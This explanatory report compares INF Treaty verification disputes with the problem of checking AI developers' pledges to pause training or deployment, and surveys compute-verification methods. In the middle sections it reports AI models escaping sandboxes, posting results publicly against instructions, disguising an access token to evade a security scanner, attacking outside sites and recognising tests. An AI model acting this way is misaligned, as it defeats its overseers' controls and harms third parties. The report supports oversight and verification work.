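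The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly until its fuel ran out, so a short test did not make the 9M729 a short-range missile. The flight from the fixed launcher showed how far it could go, and the flight from the mobile launcher showed that it was a ground-launched weapon. This reasoning works only if both flights used the same type of missile. If Russia had tested a naval missile from the fixed launcher and a shorter-range missile from the mobile one, it would not have violated the treaty.

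The Obama administration raised the matter with Moscow from 2013 and accused Russia publicly from 2014, but it did not name the missile. Christopher Ford, a National Security Council official, named it on 29 November 2017, according to CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*. The Russian foreign ministry again denied any violation and said it was willing to talk, but not under ultimatums. The treaty's own body for such disputes, the Special Verification Commission, met in November 2016 without progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, and met again in December 2017.

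The United States had told Russia more than it told the public. The State Department said it had given Moscow the names of the companies that made the missile and launcher, and the coordinates of the tests. Coats later publicly described the sequence of tests, but he released no pictures, telemetry or exact distances. Above all, he did not explain how analysts knew that the same missile had flown from both launchers. They might have compared telemetry or had a source inside the programme, and revealing either would have helped Russia hide its next missile.

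The early silence may have had reasons besides protecting sources. The Diplomat suggests that Coats's account partly explains why the Obama administration had not released "smoking gun" evidence. If the case depended on combining two sets of tests, there may have been no single picture that could prove it.

On 23 January 2019 the Russian defence ministry displayed a 9M729 launcher and missile canister near Moscow. Officers said the missile could fly only 480 kilometres, ten less than an older model, because it carried a heavier warhead. The United States and its main allies stayed away. The display confirmed that the missile existed and that Russia launched it from the ground. Only its range remained in dispute, and observers could not determine that from a closed canister.

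### Why the allies agreed and the treaty still ended

NATO governments moved towards the American view in stages. In July 2018 their leaders called a violation "the most plausible assessment", since Russia had given no credible answer. That November Coats travelled to Brussels to brief NATO defence and intelligence officials, as AFP's *US intel chief to brief NATO on US withdrawal from INF treaty* (2018) reported. A few days later the alliance's foreign ministers said outright that the 9M729 violated the treaty.

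In the House Armed Services Committee's *INF Withdrawal and the Future of Arms Control* (2019), Alexander Vershbow, a former deputy secretary general of NATO, testified that the allies had seen the evidence and supported withdrawal as a legal matter. Their agreement carries some weight because European governments had strong reasons to want the treaty to survive. But outsiders cannot tell how thoroughly the allies checked the American intelligence before accepting it.

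President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. The United States gave formal notice in February 2019, both countries suspended their obligations, and the treaty ended on 2 August. The witnesses at the February hearing all accepted that Russia was in violation but disagreed about whether leaving was wise. Richard Lugar, a former senator who had managed arms-control treaties on the Senate floor since 1987, thought the United States could more easily expose and reverse the violation by staying in the treaty. He said leaving shifted the world's attention from the Russian missile to the American withdrawal. Vershbow called the decision legally justified but politically questionable, since Putin had long wanted to escape the limits.

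Paula DeSutter, a former assistant secretary of state for verification, replied that the United States had already tried years of diplomacy while only one side complied. She also rejected an indefinite suspension. Russia had suspended a treaty on conventional forces in Europe in 2007 and had still not returned more than a decade later. She had a good case that waiting was not working, but U.S. withdrawal did not remove the missile. Vershbow warned that withdrawal would free Russia to deploy ground-launched versions of other new missiles.

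DeSutter proposed that a state's refusal to correct a breach suggests the breach was deliberate, because a state that has made a mistake will normally correct it once someone complains. Russia had often done so under the INF Treaty without admitting fault. This test is useful once the facts are clear, but it can mislead when they are not, because a state that has kept the agreement has nothing to correct and can appear to be refusing.

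### Could inspectors have measured the range?

The INF Treaty's inspection rights ended in 2001. Extending them would probably not have helped much, because they covered only the sites on the original lists and the factory gate at Votkinsk, and a different firm, Novator, designed the 9M729 missile.

A new right to examine the missile itself might have come close to settling the dispute. Russia had already admitted that the 9M729 was a ground-launched missile, so inspectors would only have had to estimate how far it could fly on a full tank, not reconstruct its tests. If its engine burned a quarter of a kilogram of fuel per kilometre, the 480 kilometres Russia claimed would take 120 kilograms of fuel, and 2,000 kilometres would take 500. A tank that held 500 kilograms would then mean Russia's figure was wrong.

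Inspectors would have needed to choose a missile from an operational unit and either open it or X-ray it. If Russia had chosen the missile, it could have prepared one with a smaller tank. Russia might have refused this examination to protect the missile's design even if its account was true, and it would certainly have asked for something in return. It had accused the United States of equipping missile-defence sites in Romania and Poland with launchers that could fire banned cruise missiles.

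Vershbow suggested an exchange of this kind. Russia could inspect the two missile-defence sites, and both sides could check that neither had deployed nuclear-armed missiles of the banned range. His proposal would have allowed conventionally armed missiles of that range, including the 9M729, perhaps up to an agreed number. The two sides would therefore not have had to settle their argument about the 9M729's range.

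### Evidence that gives away its source

Graybeal told senators that the United States had to protect its intelligence sources and keep the Soviet Union unsure of what it could see, while also convincing its own public that it could monitor SALT. He put protecting sources well ahead of the other two, because a state that does not know what its rival can detect has to be more careful. He knew of no instance in which secrecy had prevented the United States from making its case in the SCC. If necessary, he said, it could "lay the pictures on the table", as it had in the Cuban missile crisis.

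But the American commissioner had an unusually easy case to make in the SCC. Soviet officials, or at least their superiors, already knew what the SA-5 radar had been doing, so he had only to show that the United States knew too. Allies, legislators and the public cannot check an accusation against their own knowledge, so a government has to give them evidence that the accused state does not need. This is often the evidence that reveals most about how the government obtained it.

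Keeping the source secret preserves the chance of catching the next breach, but it may weaken the penalty for this one. Under the earlier deterrence rule, the chance of detection has to exceed g/(g + p), where g is the gain from cheating and p is the penalty. Suppose a government can detect 60 percent of breaches. If it keeps its evidence secret, allies stay out of the dispute and the penalty is only half the gain, so deterrence would require a detection chance above 67 percent. If it publishes, the allies join in and the penalty rises to four times the gain, which lowers the requirement to 20 percent. Publishing is then worthwhile even if losing the source cuts the detection chance to 40 percent. If the government relied on that source for nearly all its detection, and the chance falls to 10 percent, publishing would not deter the next breach.

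A secret briefing, such as the one in Brussels, is a compromise that can bring allied governments into the dispute with less risk to the source, although each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. It also takes time to arrange, and the public still has to take officials' word. DeSutter thought the government should at least have told Congress about possible violations much earlier, including those it had not yet raised with the other side. She criticised the Obama administration for not raising the Russian missile with Moscow between 2010 and 2013. By late 2018, when Coats described the tests in public, Russia had deployed several battalions of the missile.

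## Can outsiders tell whether an AI developer has kept a pledge not to train or deploy a model?

Some AI developers have promised not to train or deploy models they judge too dangerous. In 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, also paused some of their training for safety reasons. Outsiders could check whether a company had released a particular model to the public, but they depended almost entirely on the company's account of which training had stopped and when it had started again.

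### What counts as training

Developers usually train a large language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the text in a vast collection of documents, which produces a "base model". In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards successful attempts. Fine-tuning adjusts the model further, often on a smaller set of examples. Developers call running a trained model "inference".

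Suppose a company promises not to train a more powerful model, then runs three months of RL on an existing base model, and the resulting model can work alone for days. The company has broken its promise if "train" includes RL, but not if it only means building a new base model. The broader meaning matters more for the 2026 pauses because most of what the companies announced concerned RL.

### Which models a pledge covers

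A pledge also has to identify the models it covers. One way is by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those from later reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. A base model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would be below the threshold, but another 2 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning would bring the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is above it. The threshold is exact, but the developer holds the records needed to calculate the total.

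Another method is to test what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, the framework also requires safeguards during development. Capability tests are more closely tied to the danger than a count of operations, but they leave more room for judgement. OpenAI itself decides whether its model falls under the rule. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

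A company can also define a class of models by comparison with its other models. In September 2026 OpenAI paused work on "our most capable models". A model in that group in September may no longer be in it by December because the company has trained better ones. An outsider who does not know what the company has trained cannot tell which models the pause covers.

### What counts as deployment

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, made voluntary promises called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The table compares the commitments' wording with that of the two main laws.

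| | Models covered | Training | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | General-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones | "Develop", with no definition | "Deploy", with no definition |
| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | The original run plus later RL, fine-tuning and other material changes | Giving a third party the model to use, modify or copy, unless mainly to develop or evaluate it |
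| EU AI Act | "Systemic risk" presumed above 10²⁵ operations | All the computation used for training, including fine-tuning before release | "Placing on the market", the first commercial supply in the EU, paid or free |

These differences matter most for internal deployment, in which a developer uses a model inside the company without releasing it to the public. If 500 employees used an unreleased model every day to write code, OpenAI would call this a deployment, because its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. It would not be a deployment under SB 53, because no third party has the model. The EU Act generally does not treat a model as on the market if its developer uses it only for internal work. Signatories of the Seoul commitments could argue either way, as the two governments might have argued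 over what "deploy" meant at Plesetsk.

SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, and to send summaries of their assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests, so the office may know more than the public does.

Both laws also affect how companies describe their own rules. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second safety document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses the legal compute thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not depend on those thresholds, so a model can fall under one document and not the other.

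### Promises to stop under certain conditions

In the strongest Seoul commitment, a company promises not to develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the model's risks below thresholds it has set. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, lists similar commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before the right safeguards are ready.

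A pledge to pause if a dangerous capability appears before safeguards are ready is hard to check, because a company that never pauses may be keeping it. The capability may not have appeared, or the safeguards may have been ready in time. But the company may also have found the capability and carried on without them. All three cases look like ordinary training from outside. To tell them apart, an outsider would need to see the company's test results and know that the tests were thorough.

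A company can easily withdraw such a pledge. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic publishes the policy, so outsiders could see this change at once, but not whether the old pledge had ever come close to requiring a pause. The new position is also harder to check, because an outsider judging whether Anthropic should pause would have to know how dangerous its unreleased models are, how good its safeguards are, and how far behind its competitors' unreleased models are. Anthropic itself can only estimate the last of these.

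The United States had to give six months' notice before it could leave the INF Treaty, but a company can replace a voluntary policy whenever it likes. It may therefore drop a pledge before anyone has determined whether it complied.

### A pause that the public learned of afterwards

OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, that it had paused internal deployment of a model built to work alone for very long periods and had restored limited access "several weeks" earlier. It gave no dates for the pause, so outsiders cannot calculate how long it lasted. OpenAI had not promised to pause, so it broke no pledge by staying silent, but nobody outside the company could have checked the pause while it was happening.

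OpenAI described what had led to it. In one test, the company told the model to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. In another test, the model split up and disguised an access token so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

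The GitHub post was public. OpenAI closed it quickly, but others working on the same public benchmark had already read it, and several later record-setting entries cited it. Intelligence analysts used to get similar accidental evidence from missile telemetry. The post revealed something about what an unreleased model could do, but it did not show that OpenAI had then stopped its staff from using the model, or that it had let them start again.

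OpenAI also wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards since restoring access. Readers had to trust that the company was honest and that it would notice such circumvention. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to its later technical report, OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. The attack shows that a developer can be unaware of what its own models are doing, though it does not prove the July statement wrong, because that statement concerned one model under one set of safeguards.

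### What continued during the August pause

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had slowed model development after the Hugging Face attack and early signs that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a two-week pause in "deployment-focused" RL, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described as RL training "on our latest models intended for deployment". When OpenAI made the announcement, the two weeks were over, but the largest planned RL run was still on hold.

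The wording left out models that OpenAI did not intend to deploy. This is a large omission, because in its account of the attack OpenAI traced the activity to a research model that it had never meant to release. It had begun RL on several such models in May and June. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI did stop inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or reach the internet, and it restarted those runs case by case. But a reader could not tell from the phrase "two-week pause" whether RL on research models had also stopped.

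Smaller training runs and evaluations continued throughout the pause, partly to gather evidence about whether the larger run would be safe. Even an observer who could measure the electricity going into OpenAI's data centres would have struggled to check the pause, because the chips could have been using it for permitted small runs or for the forbidden large one. The observer would also have needed to know what the chips were running.

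OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*, which the company published in September. Here, too, the public learned of the restart after it happened.

### When did the September pause begin and end?

The September pause was much broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused every other training run and evaluation of its "most capable models", as well as any inference in which those models used tools, according to the statement quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The pause would last until the company had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested its defences further. OpenAI also promised never to resume training the model involved.

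Taken literally, the pause would also have covered customers using tools with a model in this group. OpenAI later wrote about resuming "internal inference", which suggests the pause applied only inside the company. This was one of the few points outsiders could have checked, because customers would have noticed if the tools had stopped working.

The reason for the pause was also somewhat unclear. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), an Associated Press story, dated the decision to Friday 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites over the summer. OpenAI's own report linked the pause to the escape on 20 September. Both may have contributed, but the reason affects what would count as fixing the problem.

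OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, but the public did not learn this until 23 October (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, The Straits Times, 2026). For 22 days, anyone relying on the company's public statements would have thought the pause was still in force. OpenAI had not promised to announce the restart promptly, so the delay was not a breach, but a true statement about a pause can mislead people if nobody updates it.

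The length of the pause is also uncertain. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed 11 days after the pause began. Counting back 11 days from 1 October gives 20 September, the day of the escape. But OpenAI "subsequently" decided on the wider pause, and if the Associated Press is right that it did so on 25 September, that pause lasted only six days.

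OpenAI probably did meet its conditions for restarting. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes new offline training environments and a large exercise in which the company's own agents tried to break out. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape sandboxes and reach the internet. A company that wanted only to look safe would have been less likely to publish this. But OpenAI set the conditions, ran the tests and judged the results. An outsider would find it even harder to check the promise about the abandoned model, because the company could continue training a copy under a different name.

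The September incident also tested a promise OpenAI had announced in August. Staff would have 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert was a false alarm, and if they could not, they would immediately pause the training run or evaluation, as Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune. In September, the run was expected to stop automatically but did not, and staff were confused about whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert, a delay the public knows about only because OpenAI published it. The 30-minute limit applied only to the most serious class of alert, so OpenAI may not have broken its rule if this alert ranked lower.

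### Riskier environments and withheld releases

Anthropic also slowed some of its work over the summer. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a simulated setting, such as a copy of a company's computer network, in which the model practises tasks.

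Only Anthropic could check most of this pause, and it also decided which environments were "higher-risk". Suppose a developer has 1,000 environments and labels 50 of them higher-risk. It can pause those 50 and truthfully announce the pause while the other 950 keep running. This may be sensible, because the 50 may pose nearly all the danger. But without a list of the environments, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer chose the 50 carefully or for convenience.

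Promises about release are easier to check. At the end of September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's November post also refers to holding the model back. Anyone can see whether a model of that name is on sale.

Outsiders cannot see whether OpenAI staff are using a model the company has withheld from release. Withholding a model also does not prevent a company from training the same base model further and selling the result under another name. The later model may be much safer, in which case the company has done what critics wanted. But if the pledge covered a class of models rather than one named model, someone has to decide whether the extra training moved the new model out of that class.

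A partial release raises a similar problem. In June 2026 Anthropic released a version of Mythos, its most cyber-capable model, that Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) called safer. If Anthropic had promised not to deploy Mythos, it could have argued that the safer version was a different product, and a critic could have replied that the underlying model was the same. The SS-25 dispute was similar, although SALT II at least specified how different a missile had to be to count as new.

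### Evidence that companies do not control

Nolan (2026) argued in the Fortune article *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that for now AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is mostly right, but some evidence reaches the public by other routes.

Models that escape can leave traces on other people's computers. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website, though OpenAI had not confirmed this. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. If a victim could show that such activity happened during a pause and came from a model the pause covered, that would be good evidence of a breach.

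However, such traces appear only when containment fails. OpenAI's decision to bar its training environments from the internet should make the public safer, but should also give outsiders fewer accidental signs of what the company is training. A developer with excellent containment could break a training pledge without leaving any traces for outsiders to find.

Employees are a more promising source because they know what is running. In early August, members of OpenAI's technical staff told a security conference that the company was slowing its testing, a few days before OpenAI published a post about it. They appear to have been speaking for the company, and an employee would need more courage to reveal that a pause was not real.

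Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave him was how he had communicated with METR, and that it gave no details. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited a "significant breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were about raising safety concerns. Balesni believed the company was accusing him of leaking its intellectual property, and he denied doing so.

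Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, and a company does have secrets that its staff must keep. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may discourage other employees from speaking up. Wang warned that employees would conclude they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups. Unexplained dismissals give an employee who sees forbidden training more reason to stay silent.

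Outside evaluators have seen more than the public, though on the company's terms. METR and Redwood Research, both non-profits, each sent a researcher into OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, a period that may have overlapped with the two-week pause. They were there to examine OpenAI's monitoring system, not to check whether RL had stopped. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and had the right to redact the broad summary given to the public.

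### Does voluntary disclosure count for anything?

The developers have a reasonable case that it does. OpenAI did not have to publish the two-and-a-half-hour delay or the tricks its model used to get past a scanner. Both admissions were embarrassing, and outsiders would probably never have discovered either. A company that publishes embarrassing facts is more believable when it reports favourable ones. OpenAI also wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, which a company would not accept just for good publicity.

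That argument is stronger for incidents than for pauses. A company has little reason to invent an embarrassing failure, so an admission is good evidence that the failure happened. But announcing a pause makes a company look responsible whether it stopped nearly all its risky training or very little of it. Outsiders could tell the two cases apart if they knew how much the pause set the company back, but they have only the company's word for that.

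Reactions to the August announcement differed along these lines. The technology site tbreak quoted Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge, who called the announcement "the case for safety by press release" and questioned whether companies' voluntary measures can work without government supervision. The analyst Zvi Mowshowitz was "very happy to see this", but added that the details and follow-through mattered.

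Reputation can also deter a false announcement, because it adds to the penalty in the earlier deterrence rule. Suppose that secretly training through a two-week pause is worth $50 million to a company. SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false statements about whether they are following their published safety frameworks, with a fine of up to $1 million per violation. If the fine were the only penalty, the chance of detection would have to be above 98 percent to deter the company. If exposure also drove away customers and staff, raising the total penalty to $450 million, a chance above 10 percent would be enough.

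So concern for its reputation could deter a company far more than the fine, if the company believes that someone would expose a violation. For a secret training run, that person would most likely be an employee. The developers' argument from reputation therefore depends on how they treat staff who speak up.

Before the Paris summit in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) also published an update on the promises it had made in Seoul and at an earlier summit at Bletchley Park in England. It cited its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, and wrote that it remained committed to fulfilling the promises. Readers could confirm that the framework existed, but the update did not let them confirm that OpenAI had followed it.

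Independent researchers face the same limit. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was about 50 percent. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The researchers could credit only public disclosures, so a company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it would have scored badly, while a false account could have earned a high score.

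## What would it take to check limits on AI training and deployment?

An inspector checking a limit on AI training needs to know that a developer's chips did what the developer declared, and that nobody carried out a forbidden run on undeclared chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the problem this way in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper for RAND, an American research organisation.

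Undeclared chips are mainly a problem for agreements between governments. A large American developer buys its chips from a few suppliers that keep records, so the main doubt about its pledges is how it uses those chips. The table lists the proposed evidence, roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Available now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | That a large data centre exists, and roughly how big it is | What its chips are doing | Yes |
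| Chip sales records | How many chips a company bought | Where they are and how it uses them | Partly |
| On-chip reporting | Where a chip is, or what it has run | Chips without the feature | Not reliably against a hostile state |
| Compute accounting | Whether declared work leaves room for a forbidden run | Undeclared chips | No |
| Re-running samples | Whether declared work happened as described | Undeclared chips | Not between rival states |
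| Resident inspectors | What is installed and, with access to records, what is running | Other sites | Yes, if the owner agrees |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Potentially any breach | Anything nobody reveals | Yes |

### How big is a forbidden training run?

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. To finish such a run in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, a developer's chips must together perform about 1.16 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the run needs about 29,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they draw about 40 megawatts.

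In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. The forbidden training run would need about 4 percent of that. A satellite can easily photograph a building this size, but the picture would look the same whether a small part of the building was training a banned model or all of it was answering customers' questions.

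### Finding data centres from outside

A separate 40-megawatt site would probably be noticed too. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a test of a data-centre classifier built by Joshua Clymer. The classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which had a capacity of 3.2 megawatts. The test therefore does not show where between 3.2 and 10 megawatts the method starts to fail. The paper acknowledges that its 10-megawatt threshold depends on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

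Large data centres stand out mainly because of their cooling. Ten megawatts of chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres but need cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. Data centres of about one megawatt can use the same kind of cooling equipment as hospitals and supermarkets, so they are much harder to identify.

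Electricity records can also help identify data centres, which draw nearly constant power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw constant power, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States alone. Inspectors can therefore use a steady load to choose which sites to check, but they can't determine from it what a site is used for. A foreign government would also need the electricity company's cooperation to see the records.

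### Tracing the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres. Several data centres can work together on one training run, so the size of any one of them may reveal little about the run. The chips also come from very few factories. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced designs.

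Monitors could therefore count new chips as they leave the factory, much as American inspectors counted missiles at Votkinsk. A hidden second factory should be less of a worry than it was with missiles. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build one for the most advanced AI chips in the next few years.

Chips already sold are harder to trace. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but the data centres it has identified hold only 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

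Some proponents are more optimistic. *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a proposed agreement between the United States and China to monitor nearly all AI chips. It cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 percent of 20.2 million would still be about 300,000 chips, about ten times as many as the run in the example needs. Those chips might be scattered among many owners and therefore useless for a large run. But Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that investigators could not rule out a deliberately hidden facility with the capacity of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. That range includes the example's 29,000 chips, though a facility at the top of it would be difficult to hide.

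### Reports from chips and cables

A chip could help prove its location by answering signals from servers in known places. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and no signal can travel faster. If a chip's answer returns within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres from the server. The chip signs its answer with a secret key so that the server can identify the chip. Scher and Thiergart regard protecting this key as the main security problem, because anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location.

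A more ambitious design would have the chip record what it had run. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method. Some chips already have related security features that protect customers' data. But the United States and China would each have to trust that the other's chips had no hidden weaknesses, and trust the companies that made them. Developers might also have to replace older chips.

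Another approach is to attach monitoring devices to existing data centres. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable. The tap turns the data into a hash, a short code that would almost certainly differ if anyone changed the data. The inspectors receive only the hashes, while the owner keeps the data. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the owner must supply the matching data to be examined in a sealed computer system. As in New START's warhead checks, the owner must commit itself before learning what the inspectors will choose.

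Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on the cables between a data centre and the outside world would add less than 0.01 percent to its upfront cost. Tapping the much heavier traffic between chips inside the building is harder. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) also proposes recording a data centre's outside traffic, but it does not cover undeclared computers. Even at a declared site, the recorded traffic is only raw evidence, and someone still has to establish that the chips did nothing else.

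### Is there room for a forbidden run?

Compute accounting compares the work a developer has declared with the total its chips could have done. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 of the chips in the example. In 100 days they provide 240 million chip-hours, and a run of 10²⁶ operations would use about 69 million of them. If inspectors can confirm how 95 percent of those hours were used, 12 million remain unexplained, which is enough for only 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, so the forbidden run cannot have taken place there.

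The same records would not be enough to verify a stricter limit. If the agreement banned runs above 10²⁵ operations, the unexplained 5 percent could include one. A larger developer would also need more complete records. With ten such data centres, the unexplained 5 percent would be 120 million chip-hours, and inspectors would have to account for more than 97 percent of its chip-hours to rule out a run of 10²⁶ operations.

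The calculation depends on knowing how fast the chips could have worked. If a developer declares that a job took a million chip-hours but it needed only half that, the rest could have been used for something else. Inspectors could measure the chips' power use and compare it with what the declared job should have drawn. Baker and colleagues list this kind of estimate among the unsolved research problems.

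It is also difficult to tell training from ordinary use by measuring power, especially with reinforcement learning, because a model attempting tasks in training uses the chips in much the same way as one answering a customer. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the hardware instead. Chips could sit in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group but only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection could carry a chatbot's answers but not the far larger flow of data needed to train one big model across many groups. SALT II's functional differences for bombers followed the same logic. But the restriction would not prevent smaller training runs within a group.

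### Repeating part of the work

Inspectors can test a declaration by repeating some of the computation. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. An inspector could take two consecutive copies, resume training from the earlier one with the declared data and code, and check whether this produces the later one. As with missile inspections, checking a small random sample can expose a large false declaration.

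The developer would have to let its model, code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets, into the system that does the checking. Scher and Thiergart propose a data centre that both sides trust, but they call this "a tall order". Cankaya's design tries to avoid relying on trusted chips by having several simple devices from different makers repeat and compare each other's calculations. It is still a working draft, and Cankaya asks engineers and arms-control specialists to find its mistakes.

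Cankaya points out that a match could fail because of a faulty chip or an error in the checking software, so a failure would not necessarily mean that the developer had cheated. If inspectors checked 10,000 pieces of work a day and one honest check in 100,000 failed, they would see about three false alarms a month. The agreement would soon collapse if they treated each one as a breach, but dismissing them all would let a cheater blame a faulty chip. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly detailed investigations, but leaves open what they would be. The Standing Consultative Commission did similar work for SALT, with far fewer cases.

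### Inspectors inside the building

Physical inspection needs the least new technology. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras now to check that none leave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspection as possible now, but warns that it is labour-intensive and that periodic visits leave gaps.

Resident inspectors could fill many of those gaps. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites the American nuclear regulator, which has had full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. A resident inspector at an AI company could check the list of jobs running on its chips and confirm a pause on the day it began. If an inspector at OpenAI had been free to announce that the company had resumed training, the public would not have waited 22 days to learn of it.

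An inspector still has to understand the list. A job called "evaluation 47" might be a test of an existing model or the training of a new one. Scher suggests using AI systems to read a company's code and alert inspectors only when they find something suspicious, which would also protect trade secrets. Inspectors would then need to know that the company had submitted all of its code and that the AI system was good at spotting suspicious code.

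Inspectors at declared sites cannot find undeclared ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, therefore provides for challenge inspections, in which one side can demand to see a site it suspects. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets members demand such inspections at any facility, and the inspected member cannot refuse. Scher notes, however, that no member has ever used this right. Under the draft, the United States and China would also keep gathering their own evidence.

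If a pledge limits what a model can do, inspectors have to test the model as well as count operations, first confirming that it is the one in use. The results may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it was "very difficult" to get results that reveal much beyond the particular settings tested. Scher adds that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Inspectors would have good reason to investigate a surprisingly high score, but a low score would be weak evidence that a model was safe.

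### People who know

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, although nobody knows how well they would work. A secret training run needs people to plan it, operate the chips and pay the bills. If 200 people know about it and each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. If only 20 people know, the chance falls to 18 percent.

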